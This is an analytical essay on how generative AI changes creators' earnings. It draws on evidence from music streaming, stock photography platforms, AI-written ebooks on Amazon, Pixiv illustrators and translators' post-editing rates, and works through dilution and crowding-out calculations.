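AI could still reduce R if people made their own songs instead of subscribing to other people's. This has hardly begun, as Suno has about two million subscribers while 837 million people use paid music streaming accounts. Friedrichsen and colleagues suggest that the royalty pool could also shrink because listeners would pay less for a service if most of the music they found there was labelled as AI-made. Services have an obvious reason to prevent this, and their recent rules suggest that they are aware of it.

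The recovery from Napster is also a poor guide to the effects of AI-made songs. Streaming won listeners back by offering the same songs more conveniently than file sharing did, and the musicians who made them received some of the money. A similar offer would not win back a listener who is content with an AI-made song. Musicians will depend more on what services choose to recommend and pay for, and on whether listeners care who made the music.

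One lesson from the streaming years still applies, which is that industry revenue can recover without most musicians earning a living from recordings. The number of artists on British streaming services had already doubled before people could generate songs from text prompts, and AI adds to that competition. AI should have the most effect where plays are easiest to replace.

Small bands also benefited from file sharing, because someone who downloaded their song might later buy a concert ticket. People don't discover a human musician's concerts through an AI-made song. Performers with a following can still tour, but someone who records anonymous piano pieces for sleep playlists has no audience to sell tickets to, and AI labels will probably do little for her. Her position is closer to a stock photographer's than to that of a band in 1999.

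## Stock photography: cheap entry before and after AI images

Stock photographers usually license their pictures through an agency, which keeps part of each fee. The buyers are mostly businesses and publishers, who rarely care who took a picture. Cheap digital cameras let amateurs into this market after 2000, and AI image generators brought in another wave of sellers after 2022. Both waves show the entry effect, so the first is an obvious precedent for the second.

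### From $100 pictures to subscriptions

The first digital SLR, the type of camera most professionals came to use, cost more than $24,000 in 1991. In 2010 people bought more than 11 million digital SLRs, many for less than $500, according to the 2012 annual report of Shutterstock, an online picture agency. Digital photographers also don't pay for film, so an extra picture costs them almost nothing.

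iStockphoto, which grew out of a free picture exchange among graphic designers, gave amateurs a place to sell their work. By 2006 it had about 22,000 contributors, including students, engineers and homemakers. *The Rise of Crowdsourcing*, Jeff Howe's 2006 article for *Wired*, describes how a professional photographer named Harmel lost a sale to them. A museum negotiated with him for weeks, then licensed 56 pictures from iStockphoto for about $1 each. Howe calculated that the site had undercut Harmel by more than 99%.

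Harmel earned about $69,000 from 100 stock pictures in 2000 and $59,000 from more than 1,000 in 2005. After inflation, his earnings fell by about a quarter in total and by over 90% per picture.

Shutterstock, which opened in 2003, sold microstock, the trade's name for cheap pictures sold in large numbers. It sold subscriptions instead of single pictures until 2008, when it began offering both. By 2012 a customer could pay $249 for a month and download up to 25 pictures a day. That worked out to $2.49 per picture for someone who downloaded 100, and 33 cents for someone who used the full allowance for 30 days. Across all its plans, including single pictures, customers paid an average of $2.23 per picture. Traditional agencies typically still charged more than $100 for a high-resolution picture. Selling Stock's *Leading Photographers Say Microstock Revenue Falling* reported complaints from some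 photographers that Shutterstock was converting its rivals' customers to subscriptions.

The percentage of revenue that agencies paid contributors changed much less than their prices. *iStockphoto Reveals Contributor Earnings* (Stern, 2008) reports that iStockphoto paid contributors $20.9 million of its $71.9 million revenue in 2007, or 29%. *Survey of the Global Stock Image Market 2012* (Glückler and Panitz, 2013) found that 104 mostly traditional suppliers paid photographers 24% of revenue. Some of those suppliers were archives or photographers' cooperatives, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the contributors' share, c, fell.

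R is harder to estimate. *Stock Photo Market Statistics* (Pickerell, 2012) estimated that customers spent $1.4 billion on still pictures in 2011, after a fall of about 20% during the recession and roughly three flat years. Consultants working for Shutterstock put the 2011 market at about $4 billion, but they included video, templates and fonts.

### What contributors earned

Shutterstock's payments to contributors grew quickly, but the number of contributors eventually grew much faster. The figures below come from the trade newsletter Selling Stock, starting with Pickerell's *Shutterstock Reports $235.5 Million For 2013* (2014) and ending with *Shutterstock 2018 Financial Results*.

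| Year | Contributors | Royalties | Average per contributor | Average per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 55,000 | $66 million | $1,200 | $2.00 |
| 2015 | 100,000 | $124 million | $1,240 | – |
| 2016 | 190,000 | $138 million | $728 | $1.19 |
| 2018 | about 650,000 | $166 million | $256 | $0.65 |

Until 2015, average earnings per contributor did not fall as more people joined, because sales grew just as fast. Selling Stock's *Shutterstock 2015 Financial Results* shows contributors earning slightly more on average than two years earlier. The number of contributors then almost doubled in a single year, while royalties rose by only about 12%.

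Average income per contributor fell by almost 80% between 2013 and 2018, but that overstates what an established photographer lost. Many of the newcomers probably uploaded little, and Selling Stock's *Shutterstock 2016 Financial Results* notes that it was unclear how many of them supplied still pictures at all. Average income per image is a better guide, and it fell by about two-thirds. This is dilution, in which income per work falls because the number of works grows faster than spending on them. Customers made about 3.3 downloads for every picture in the collection in 2012, 1.5 in 2016 on Shutterstock's own figures, and about one in 2017, according to Selling Stock's *Shutterstock 2017 Financial Results*.

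A photographer could make up for dilution by uploading more, as Harmel did. But at 65 cents an image, she would have needed about 90,000 images on Shutterstock to earn his $59,000.

Most contributors earned less than the average. In 2018, 3,000 to 4,000 of them had more than 10,000 images each, and at least one had over a million. Selling Stock's *Downloads At iStock 56% Lower Than 2010* estimates that 423 top sellers accounted for about 35% of all iStockphoto downloads by 2012. There are no comparable figures for the 1990s, so we can't tell whether the share of income going to top photographers rose or fell.

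Revenue became more concentrated among picture suppliers. Glückler and Panitz found that European suppliers' mean revenue fell slightly, from €821,000 in 2007 to €778,000 in 2011, while the median fell from €260,000 to €100,000. The largest fifth of firms increased their share of revenue from 72% to 83%. However, only about one in ten firms answered the survey, and many large microstock agencies did not. The financial crisis had also cut advertising budgets. Nobody seems to have followed individual stock photographers' incomes through the whole transition, which is a serious gap in a precedent that forecasters often cite.

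### A platform lets in AI images

The evidence on AI images is much better. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest stock-image platforms, which they do not name. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. It did not allow AI images that showed brands or illustrated news, so a search for "tennis ball" could return AI images but a search for "Starbucks" could not.

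Goldberg and Lam compared about 1,450 ordinary keywords with 395 brand keywords. Together these covered about 3.3 million images from 62,000 sellers, mostly individuals and small firms. If monthly uploads doubled under "tennis ball" and rose by 10% under "Starbucks", they would treat the 10% as growth that would have happened without AI, and attribute the further 82% increase (2.0 ÷ 1.1 = 1.82) to AI.

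The platform charged the same for every picture and paid sellers 33% of the net price. Sellers could not undercut one another, so more competition could reduce a picture's chance of selling but not its price.

*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) repeats the study's headline results: active sellers rose by 88%, new images by 78% and total sales by 39%, while sellers working without AI fell by 23%. The figures for images and sales are too low because they are changes in logarithms reported as percentages. The correct figures are 119% for images, which the study's detailed results also give, and 48% for sales.

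Goldberg and Lam's later, revised estimates appear in the abstract of a talk by Goldberg, the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026).

| Effect of admitting AI images | 2025 version, converted | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +89% | +47% |
| Sellers working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
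| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

Both versions show crowding out, in which human creators produce less or leave because of competing AI-made work, but the versions differ on average sales per seller. In the 2025 version, the number of sellers grew faster than sales, which implies that sales per active seller fell by about 22%. In the 2026 version, sales grew faster, and sales per seller rose by about 24%. For sellers working without AI, the same calculation gives a fall of about 12% in the 2025 version and almost no change in the 2026 version.

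The number of sellers working without AI doesn't measure how many people make a living from stock photography. A photographer who switches entirely to AI drops out of the count even if she earns more than before, and one who stops uploading may still earn from her old pictures.

Part of the decline came before the platform admitted any AI images. In the six months after the announcement, the number of sellers working without AI fell by about 16%. Some may have left because they expected to lose sales. Businesses may also have begun making their own pictures with generators such as Midjourney, which would hurt sellers of tennis-ball pictures more than sellers of Starbucks pictures. If so, the study's estimate of the policy's effect includes some losses that AI would have caused anyway.

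### More sales, but a lower chance for each picture

Before the policy, about 24% of new pictures in ordinary keywords sold. At that rate, a keyword that received 100 new pictures a month would have 24 sales. If it receives 200 after AI arrives and 34 sell, sales rise by 42%, but a picture's chance of selling falls from 24% to 17%. If 80 of the 200 are made without AI and 16 of those sell, the people who made them lose a third of their sales in a growing market. Goldberg and Lam estimate that a new picture's chance of selling actually fell by about five percentage points.

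Sales can grow without a price cut because a buyer who sees more pictures is more likely to find a suitable one. But buyers pay for a monthly allowance of pictures, so a subscriber who uses all ten of her downloads instead of seven generates three more sales without spending more. Sales can therefore grow faster than R.

The growth in total sales is also the least certain result. Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold, but not when or how often, so they assumed every sale happened in the month the picture appeared. When they spread sales over the months that pictures usually take to sell, the estimated growth dropped from 48% to 13%. The estimated fall in sales of pictures made without AI hardly changed, at 34%.

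The study's findings on variety have also changed. The 2025 version found that AI images made the selection more varied, but the 2026 abstract reports that AI images cluster around similar characteristics, which may limit their value. It also reports that sellers who don't use AI have moved into niches.

Goldberg and Lam measured concentration rather than top share, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of sellers' percentage shares of sales and reaches 10,000 when one seller makes every sale. The index hardly changed across all sellers, but among those working without AI it rose by about 540 points, compared with an average of 1,400, so a few sellers made a larger share of that group's sales. Whether AI made this market more unequal therefore depends partly on whether the forecaster counts people who sell AI images as creators.

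### Niche subjects and pictures of people

Goldberg and Lam divided the keywords by size, at 374 images, and separately by whether they mainly returned pictures of people. These are the 2025 estimates, converted to percentages:

| Keywords | New images | Total sales | New images made without AI | Sales of images made without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +163% | +63% | −13% | −23% |
| Large | +85% | +35% | −25% | −38% |
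| People | +145% | +59% | −17% | −32% |
| Other subjects | +87% | +33% | −23% | −31% |

AI expanded niche subjects most, probably because few people had found it worthwhile to photograph them. In most of Goldberg and Lam's estimates, sellers working without AI lost more sales in large keywords than in small ones, which does not fit their warning that niche markets are particularly at risk. But the chance that a new picture made without AI would sell fell by about seven percentage points in small keywords and four in large ones, which supports the warning.

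Anyone who uploads a picture of a person must supply a model release, the person's signed permission. Goldberg and Lam suggest that this rule helped photographers who hire real models distinguish their work. These photographers cut their output less than photographers of other subjects did, but their sales fell just as much, so the rule may have given them a reason to keep working but not protected their income.

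### From sales to income

The study counts sales on one platform, but many contributors sell the same pictures on several. A photographer's income also depends on her older pictures, how much each subscription pays and what she spends on travel and models. Someone making AI images spends much less, so two sellers with equal royalties can have very different incomes.

Evidence from a second agency is weaker. Notebookcheck's *AI-generated images found to make more money on Adobe Stock* reported figures from sellers who chose to use a sales-tracking service, so they may be unusually businesslike. About 9% of their AI images seem to have sold at least once, compared with 13% of all their images. Most of the sellers who used AI did so for either about a tenth of their uploads or almost all of them.

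Stock buyers care little who made a picture, so the result should carry over best to work such as background music and generic textbook illustrations. Artists with followers may also be affected. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that illustrators on the art-sharing site Pixiv posted less after an AI launch.

### Contributor funds

Some contributors can also earn money when AI companies train on their pictures. In 2022 Shutterstock announced a Contributor Fund for artists whose work had trained AI software, according to *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023). Shutterstock also said it would reject images made with any generator except OpenAI's. Reliable totals for agencies' payments from such funds are hard to find, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the payments offset much of the lost sales.

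The payment per picture is likely to be small because agencies have so many pictures. If an agency divided $10 million equally among 100 million pictures, each would earn ten cents. A contributor with 392 pictures, the Shutterstock average in 2018, would receive $39, and one with 10,000 would receive $1,000. As with the Anthropic settlement, newcomers would get almost nothing from a payment for past training.

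### When buyers make their own pictures

In the 2000s a business that wanted a cheap picture had to license one from someone. Now it can generate one itself, and no contributor earns anything. Goldberg and Lam think buyers on the platform they studied are less likely to do this, because they pay the platform largely for reputable sourcing and clear copyright. But the data end in 2024, and image generators have improved a great deal since then.

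*The Silent Collapse*, from the picture agencies' trade body CEPIC, puts the possible loss at $232–698 million a year. That range comes simply from assuming that AI replaces 5–15% of demand for stock images. A forecaster could learn more from agencies' picture revenue, excluding income from AI licensing. If that revenue falls while businesses use more pictures than ever, many buyers have probably stopped licensing pictures, and forecasts based on the 2000s will be too optimistic.

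## Books and online illustration: whether more AI-made work lowers other creators' earnings

On the stock-image platform that Goldberg and Lam studied, people working without AI lost sales to AI images. Unlike stock buyers, readers of novels and followers of illustrators are often loyal to a particular person. That loyalty might protect creators from losing sales to AI work, or it might protect only the best known.

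The effect of a new AI-written novel on other novelists' earnings depends largely on whether its buyers would otherwise have bought someone else's novel or nothing. Suppose 100 novelists each publish one book a year in a small genre, and readers spend $100,000 on them. Other people then add 100 AI-written novels, which earn $20,000 in total. If that $20,000 would otherwise not have been spent on novels, the market grows to $120,000. If it would all have been spent on the original 100 novels, sales of those novels fall to $80,000.

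| | Before | AI novels attract new spending | AI novels take existing spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' total spending | $100,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Average per novel, all novels | $1,000 | $600 | $500 |
| Average per novel, the 100 novelists | $1,000 | $1,000 | $800 |

Average income per novel falls sharply in both cases, so it can't show whether the 100 novelists lost anything. Dilution harms them only if it reduces their own books' earnings, and a forecaster must use the last row to check that.

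### How more releases can improve the hundredth-best book

Waldfogel explained the supply of good music after Napster by arguing that when nobody can predict which attempts will succeed, more attempts produce more successes. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) extends this explanation to books. But AI can also change the quality of the books, so the model has to include both the number of releases and their average quality. Quality here means whatever makes people buy a book, so a badly written bestseller counts as high quality.

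If releases double and average quality stays the same, the hundredth-best book must be better than before, because there are twice as many good books to rank. If average quality also falls, the hundredth-best book could be better or worse, depending on the size of each change. Here is an invented example in which quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, releases triple and the average drops by 5 points.

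| | 1,000 releases | 3,000 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Average book | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Tenth-best book | 73.3 | 72.1 |
| Hundredth-best book | 62.8 | 63.3 |
| Three-hundredth-best book | 55.2 | 57.8 |

The average book is worse after the change, but from about the hundredth-best book down, the book at each rank is better than the one that held that rank before. The very best books don't improve, because exceptional books are so rare on a bell curve that lowering the average removes more of them than the extra releases add. Ten books scored 73.3 or more before the change, and about seven do afterwards.

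The model describes the books readers can choose from, not what authors earn. In the example, the book that used to rank hundredth has the same score as before, but about 112 books now match or beat that score, so its author faces about a dozen more rivals at or above that level.

### What happened on Amazon

Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's search page to count new English-language ebooks in 30 categories for each month from 2020 to 2025. About ten million came out over the six years. They drew a random sample of 331,360 and recorded how many ratings each had by April 2026, as a substitute for sales. They projected every book's total to six years after release, because older books have had longer to collect ratings.

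The researchers ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and counted a book as AI unless Pangram judged the whole preview to be human. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced, but release counts provide a rough check. Monthly releases tripled from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. If AI accounted for all of that growth, it would make up about two-thirds of the latest releases, close to the little over 60% that the detector found.

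Growth varied widely by genre. Releases in the busiest month of 2025 were 9.1 times those in the busiest month of 2022 for travel and 3.1 times for romance, but only 1.3 times for literature and fiction. American copyright registrations show no similar surge, so this is mainly a change in what people upload to Amazon.

Most AI books had few readers. AI books averaged 5.9 ratings, compared with 81.9 for other books, although many of the other books had been on sale for longer. Among books from the same category and month, those with AI text had about 61% fewer ratings on average.

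Much of that gap comes from who uses AI. More than 40% of releases by authors who debuted after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of releases by returning authors. Among returning authors, those who had been least successful used AI most. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the books that used AI in 2023 had about 35% fewer ratings, and the difference shrank over the next two years. They attribute the narrowing to better software rather than to authors' practice with it. If successful authors take up AI in larger numbers, AI books will become stronger competitors than they are on average today.

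The model's prediction about ranks held up fairly well. In categories with more releases, the 200 most-rated books of each month were no better, but books further down the list were. The January 2026 version of the study estimated that a book ranked 100th in its category and month typically sells 686 copies in five years, and one ranked 1,000th typically sells 57. At $3 a copy, the author of the lower-ranked book would earn $171, which is too little to live on, though readers may well benefit from better books at that rank.

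In eight smaller categories where Reimers and Waldfogel collected every title, releases by authors who were already publishing before AI held steady until mid-2023 and then rose. The latest revision, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), adds that these authors' output of books without AI text remained stable. These results show no sign of the crowding out that Goldberg and Lam found among stock images. But there is no comparison group, so established authors might have written more without competition from AI.

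An author can also publish as many books as before and earn less from each. Ratings per human-written book stayed roughly constant, which is more reassuring, but the figures for recent books rely on projections. A novel from 2025 had been on sale for at most a little over a year when the researchers counted its ratings, so they assumed it would keep finding readers as older books do now. That assumption may not hold if the number of releases keeps growing.

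### How the estimated gain to readers shrank

The study's main result is a gain in consumer surplus, the difference between what readers were willing to pay and what they paid. The estimate of this gain has fallen substantially since January.

| Version | What it compares | Gain to readers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Books produced as in 2023–25 with books produced as in 2020–22 | 21% at the actual number of releases; 53% if releases triple |
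| NBER summary, May 2026 | The same | About 5%; about 10% |
| May 2026 revision | Each year's releases with and without AI books | 0.4% for 2023, 3.3% for 2024, 7.2% for 2025 |
| Latest revision | AI books' contribution | "Only modestly" positive |

*How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from NBER, the American research bureau that issued the study, gives much lower figures than the January version for what looks like the same comparison, without explaining the change. The May revision makes a different and better comparison. The January version counted every change between the two periods as an effect of AI, including any extra books that people wrote unaided, while the revision removes only the books in which the detector found AI text. The revision replaces the earlier estimate of a gain of "a quarter to a half".

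All the estimates also depend on how readily readers swap one book for another, which Reimers and Waldfogel represent with σ, a number from 0 to 1. Their model assumes that people could read far more books than they do, so σ is roughly the fraction of a new book's sales that would otherwise have gone to other books. At 0, all sales of AI books would be additional, and at 1 they would all come at the expense of other books. Reimers and Waldfogel took 0.443 from their earlier work on book reviews and did not estimate it again for AI books. They therefore assumed, rather than measured, whether AI books expand the market.

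Its formula also implies a loss for authors, though the study doesn't report one. Let k be the combined appeal of all books, with AI books included, divided by the appeal of the human-written books alone. Total sales then change by a factor of about k^(1−σ), and sales of each human-written book by about k^(−σ). In such a market the gain to readers is almost the same as the growth in total sales, so the 7.2% gain for 2025 gives a k of about 1.13. Reimers and Waldfogel tried two other values of σ, which give these results:

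| σ | Gain to readers, 2025 | Implied change in sales of human-written books |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | About −3% |
| 0.443 | 7.2% | About −5% |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | About −9% |

Authors lose more when readers gain less, because a small gain means AI books mostly replaced books people would have read anyway. Ratings data vary so much from book to book that a 5% loss would be hard to see, so the stable ratings of human-written books don't rule it out.

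### Sales of self-published novels

Ratings are only a proxy for earnings, but a second study used sales. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels through a detector and matched them to Amazon sales records. The novels came out between January 2023 and March 2026, in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime. The sample excluded titles with almost no sales activity.

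The researchers classed a book as having substantial AI text if the detector flagged more than a quarter of it. These books made up 20% of titles but 11.3% of revenue in the weeks around publication, so they earned about half as much on average as other books. A few did very well. According to Krass in *AI-Assisted Writing*, one sold more than 80,000 copies in a year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's commission. Coral Hart, who used chatbots to publish 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year, reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, an average of 250 per novel.

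The study's sample contains no books published before January 2023, so the catalogue started almost empty and had to grow quickly with or without AI. This makes the growth figures the study's weakest evidence of dilution, though they are the easiest to quote. The catalogue grew 38-fold and the number of books selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold, while quarterly revenue grew only about ninefold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half.

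Suppose authors release 1,000 books every quarter, and each book earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. Someone who starts with an empty catalogue and adds each new release will count 1,000 books earning $1 million in the first quarter and 13,000 books earning $2.2 million in the thirteenth. Average revenue per book falls by 83% only because most of the catalogue is now old, while new books earn as much as they did at the start.

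The study's other comparison avoids this problem by measuring every book's revenue over the same period, from its first pre-orders to 90 days after release. Among books with no AI text, revenue per title was lower for those released in 2025 than for those released in 2023 in seven of the eight genres. This figure, shown in the last row of the novelists' table, suggests losses for people who don't use AI. The drop can't come from many unsuccessful AI books lowering the average, because the comparison excludes them.

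This result is still observational. Readers may have tired of some genres for other reasons, and the people who self-published without AI in 2025 may have been less experienced than those who did so in 2023. Some may also have used AI that the detector missed. Revenue per title did not fall in one genre, the group that combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text arrived last and was least common. That is some evidence against a general slump, but it is only one genre out of eight, and fantasy may simply have been popular.

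Books with no AI text also held fewer of the top 25 places in genres and months with more AI text. Their share was about 88% where AI text was least common and about 63% where it was most common. Again, AI publishers may have chosen genres where newcomers were already doing well.

Human-written books had a smaller lead over AI books in genres with many titles on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers pay about $12 a month and can try unfamiliar authors at no extra cost, which probably helps AI books. Amazon divides a monthly fund among authors by pages read, so AI books can reduce other authors' share, much as AI tracks do in a pro-rata pool. The sales data don't separate Kindle Unlimited loans from purchases, so the study's revenue figures only roughly approximate what authors received.

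Amazon requires publishers to disclose to it when AI has generated a book's text, but it doesn't share that information with readers. If readers want to avoid AI books, their preference therefore helps a novelist less than the same preference among listeners helps a singer on a music service that labels AI tracks.

### How both book studies can be right

The two studies mostly measured different things, though they seem to disagree about whether AI books hurt other authors. Reimers and Waldfogel measured how many books established authors release and how much readers gain. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured revenue per book. A romance author who released four novels in 2023 and four in 2025 shows no decline in output, even if each of the later ones earned 10% less. Her readers may be better off, because they have more to choose from.

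Their findings about the most successful books are also compatible. In the Amazon-wide study, the top 200 books in a category attracted no more readers after releases surged. In the fiction study, AI books took some of the top 25 places. Sales at a given rank, such as twentieth in romance, can stay the same while the royalties go to someone else.

The studies also covered different parts of the market. Much of the growth across Amazon was in travel guides, self-help and other non-fiction, and the Amazon averages include books from traditional publishers. The fiction study looked only at self-published novels, whose readers get through many similar books and often borrow them, so losses should appear there first. An average across 30 categories could hide those losses, much as a national figure for musicians' jobs would have hidden the jobs lost by cinema pianists.

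The detectors also worked from different amounts of text. A novel whose AI-written passages begin in chapter six would pass as human in a 1,000-word preview, but not in a scan of the whole book. If the better-selling AI novels tend to be like this, the preview method would understate how well AI books sell.

The gap between the two studies narrows further when we compare AI books' share of the market. With a k of 1.13, the reader model implies that AI books account for about 12% of all use of 2025 releases. In the fiction study, books with substantial AI text made up 12% of copies sold. The match is partly luck, because the periods and categories differ. Still, both studies are consistent with AI books having a modest share of readers and taking perhaps half of them from other authors.

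For self-published genre novelists, a forecaster could reasonably start with a loss of 3–9% for 2025 and expect it to grow. The loss could be larger on Kindle Unlimited. There is much less evidence about novelists with traditional publishers, and almost none about literary fiction. The fiction study gives some support to Judge Chhabria's suggestion that AI could harm authors by flooding the market, but a court would want to know how much of the fall in revenue AI caused, which can't be determined from either study.

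### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Unlike both book studies, the study of Pixiv includes a comparison group of similar creators whom AI affected much less. Pixiv is a Japanese site where people post drawings in the style of anime and manga, which anyone can view for free. Artists earn money when viewers subscribe, commission work or buy printed books, so losing attention can lower their income.

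On 3 October 2022, an American company released the NovelAI Image Generator, which drew anime-style images unusually well and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, AI images made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. The generator produced somewhat different results each time, even from the same request, which hardly matters in a single picture but makes it hard to keep a comic character's hair and jacket the same in every panel.

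Kim and colleagues used this difference to estimate AI's effect. They followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch, and compared how the two groups changed up to March 2023. The comic artists were the comparison group, like the brand keywords in Goldberg and Lam's study. The two groups' posting had moved together before the launch.

| Outcome | Change for illustrators relative to comic artists |
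|---|---|
| Posts per month, all illustrators | −10.1% |
| Posts, illustrators who mostly linked to sites where they sell work | −14.3% |
| Posts, the most prolific 1% | About −15% |
| Posts, the less prolific half | About +7% |
| Bookmarks per post per month | −28.5% to −32.4% |

A bookmark saves a picture to a viewer's personal collection, so it is a better sign of interest than a view. Bookmarks fell about three times as much as posts. Illustrators mostly kept working, but each picture had a smaller audience. Measures of output alone, including the Amazon study's figures on established authors, could miss this kind of loss.

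Some of the fall looks like dilution. If viewers had given out the same number of bookmarks as before, and AI pictures had received an average share, human illustrations would have lost about 22%. The estimated loss is larger, perhaps because some viewers turned to comics. If so, the comparison would overstate the harm, since gains for comic artists widen the gap between the groups. But AI also reached comics a little, which would make the comparison understate the harm.

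Kim and colleagues found further evidence that competition from AI pictures was responsible. Much of the work on Pixiv is fan art, and AI users favoured some series and games over others. Bookmarks fell by roughly a further 11% for every additional ten AI illustrations per hundred illustrations that people had posted monthly before the launch. Posts fell by only about 1.5% more, which could be due to chance. Illustrators in the most affected areas began to avoid the descriptive tags that AI users favoured and to draw characters from more series.

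Fewer than 0.5% of existing illustrators used AI for most of their later posts, and newcomers produced about nine-tenths of the AI pictures. Those newcomers averaged 15 posts a month, while existing illustrators averaged fewer than two. On Amazon, by contrast, established authors have taken up AI to some extent, which helps explain why their total output rose while illustrators' output fell. AI books built up over three years, while AI pictures reached a fifth of new illustrations within weeks.

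The increase among the less prolific half is harder to explain. Kim and colleagues speculate that less experienced artists used AI for sketches or details without declaring it. The artists who cut back most were the most likely to depend on the income, so the number earning a living could fall while the number of active artists stays steady.

The technical limit that protected comic artists has probably weakened, since image generators have become much better at keeping a character consistent since March 2023, when the data end. A forecaster shouldn't assume that comics are still safe just because they were safe in the first six months.

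Six months is also too short to show the full effect on income. Suppose an illustrator has 200 paying subscribers, and each month 5% leave and 10 new ones join. If she loses attention to AI-made work and only seven join each month, she still has about 172 subscribers after a year, a fall of 14%. The number eventually settles at 140, 30% below where she started, even if she loses no more attention.

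## Translation: the machine drafts and the translator corrects

Illustrators on Pixiv lost viewers to other people's AI pictures, but translators usually lose income because the client gives part of the job to a machine and pays them only for the rest. This is task automation, and translators have lived with it longer than any other creators in the five precedents.

### How the job changed

Clients traditionally paid translators by the word to translate whole texts. Translation memory was the first widely used software to change this. It stores each finished sentence beside the original and offers the old translation when the same sentence, or a similar one, appears in a later document. Clients then began asking for discounts on repeated text. If a 10,000-word manual repeats 4,000 words from last year's edition, and the client pays a quarter of the usual rate for those, the translator earns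 as much as she would for 7,000 new words.

Developers also need paired sentences to train machine translation software. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) argues that translators were therefore teaching AI long before they felt threatened by it. Researchers first developed and tested the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, on machine translation.

Google Translate launched in 2006, but its early output was often clumsy. From 2016, neural machine translation produced much more fluent text, and agencies increasingly sent translators a machine's draft to correct. This work, called post-editing, pays less per word than full translation. Large language models, which came into wide use from 2022, can follow instructions about tone and terminology, so they can do some of the correcting too.

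Many translators dislike post-editing. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) compares it to sewing one seam instead of making the whole garment. The translators in that study found uses for AI tools but objected to clients and agencies using them to reduce the translator's role. A bad draft can also take longer to fix than translating from scratch.

### A lower rate and the break-even volume

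Post-editing pays 50–70% of what full translation used to pay, according to a Boing Boing article that Hult (2026) shared on a mailing list in *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"*. The article's own prices, $0.05–0.15 a word for post-editing and $0.15–0.30 for human translation, imply a bigger cut of two-thirds at the bottom of the range and half at the top. Neither figure comes from a systematic survey, so the example below uses a rate cut of 40%.

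A translator works at 300 words an hour for 15 cents a word, which is $45 an hour. In 1,500 paid hours a year, she translates 450,000 words and earns $67,500. Her clients then switch to post-editing at 9 cents a word, and she can correct 500 words an hour. She still earns $45 an hour, but her annual income now depends on how many words clients send her.

| | Full translation | Post-editing, same volume | Post-editing, 30% more words | Post-editing, break-even |
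|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words a year | 450,000 | 450,000 | 585,000 | 750,000 |
| Paid hours | 1,500 | 900 | 1,170 | 1,500 |
| Income | $67,500 | $40,500 | $52,650 | $67,500 |

The break-even volume is

old volume × (old rate ÷ new rate)

A translator whose per-word rate is cut by 40% needs to translate 67% more words to earn what she did before. With a 30% cut she would need 43% more, and if the rate halved she would need twice as many.

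She also has to work 67% faster to keep her hourly pay the same. She has some control over her speed, but very little over the volume of work. She could do other paid work in the 600 hours that post-editing frees up, if she can find it. If the drafts are poor and she can correct only 400 words an hour, she earns $36 an hour and must work 1,875 hours to reach her old income.

The break-even volume for translators as a group also depends on how many translators there are. If their number grows by 10%, total paid words must rise by 83% to keep average income the same.

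### Jobs that never appeared

The best evidence on employment comes from the United States. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets after 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app. They used interest in Google Translate in each area as a measure of adoption and found that translator employment did worse where adoption was higher.

Adoption and employment could move together for other reasons, such as a change in local industry. The study therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use machine translation but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. It also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Both supported the main result.

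A small rise in the use of Google Translate was associated with a drop of about 0.7% in translator job growth, according to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025). Frey puts the total at about 28,000 fewer jobs for translators and interpreters between 2010 and 2023 than would otherwise have emerged. These are mostly jobs that employers never created, so the occupation could still grow during that period. In June 2024, Michigan Public reported that the expected mass loss of translators' jobs had not yet happened.

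The estimate could be too low because immigration probably increases both the use of Google Translate and the need for interpreters, which would hide some of the harm. The data also end in 2023, so they provide little evidence about large language models.

Lightcast, which sells data on job advertisements, reported in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) that translation apps had not cut the number of advertisements for language professionals. This can be true alongside the American study's finding, because Lightcast described the total number, while Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared places that used machine translation more with places that used it less. If advertisements rose by 5% in a city that used it more and by 15% in a city that used it less, the total would rise even if machine translation had held back growth in the first city.

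### Why headcount could grow while rates fell

Suppose machine drafts make translators 25% faster, rates per word fall by 30%, and clients respond by ordering 40% more words. The work then takes 12% more hours (1.40 ÷ 1.25 = 1.12), so there are jobs for more translators, but each hour pays 12.5% less (0.70 × 1.25 = 0.875). Someone who looked only at employment would think the profession was doing well because they would miss the fall in hourly pay.

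Employment falls once clients stop sending some of the text to translators. If they publish a quarter of those words straight from the machine, translators' total hours are 16% lower than at the start. This second stage is harder for a translator to adapt to than a lower rate, because she can't make up for it by working faster.

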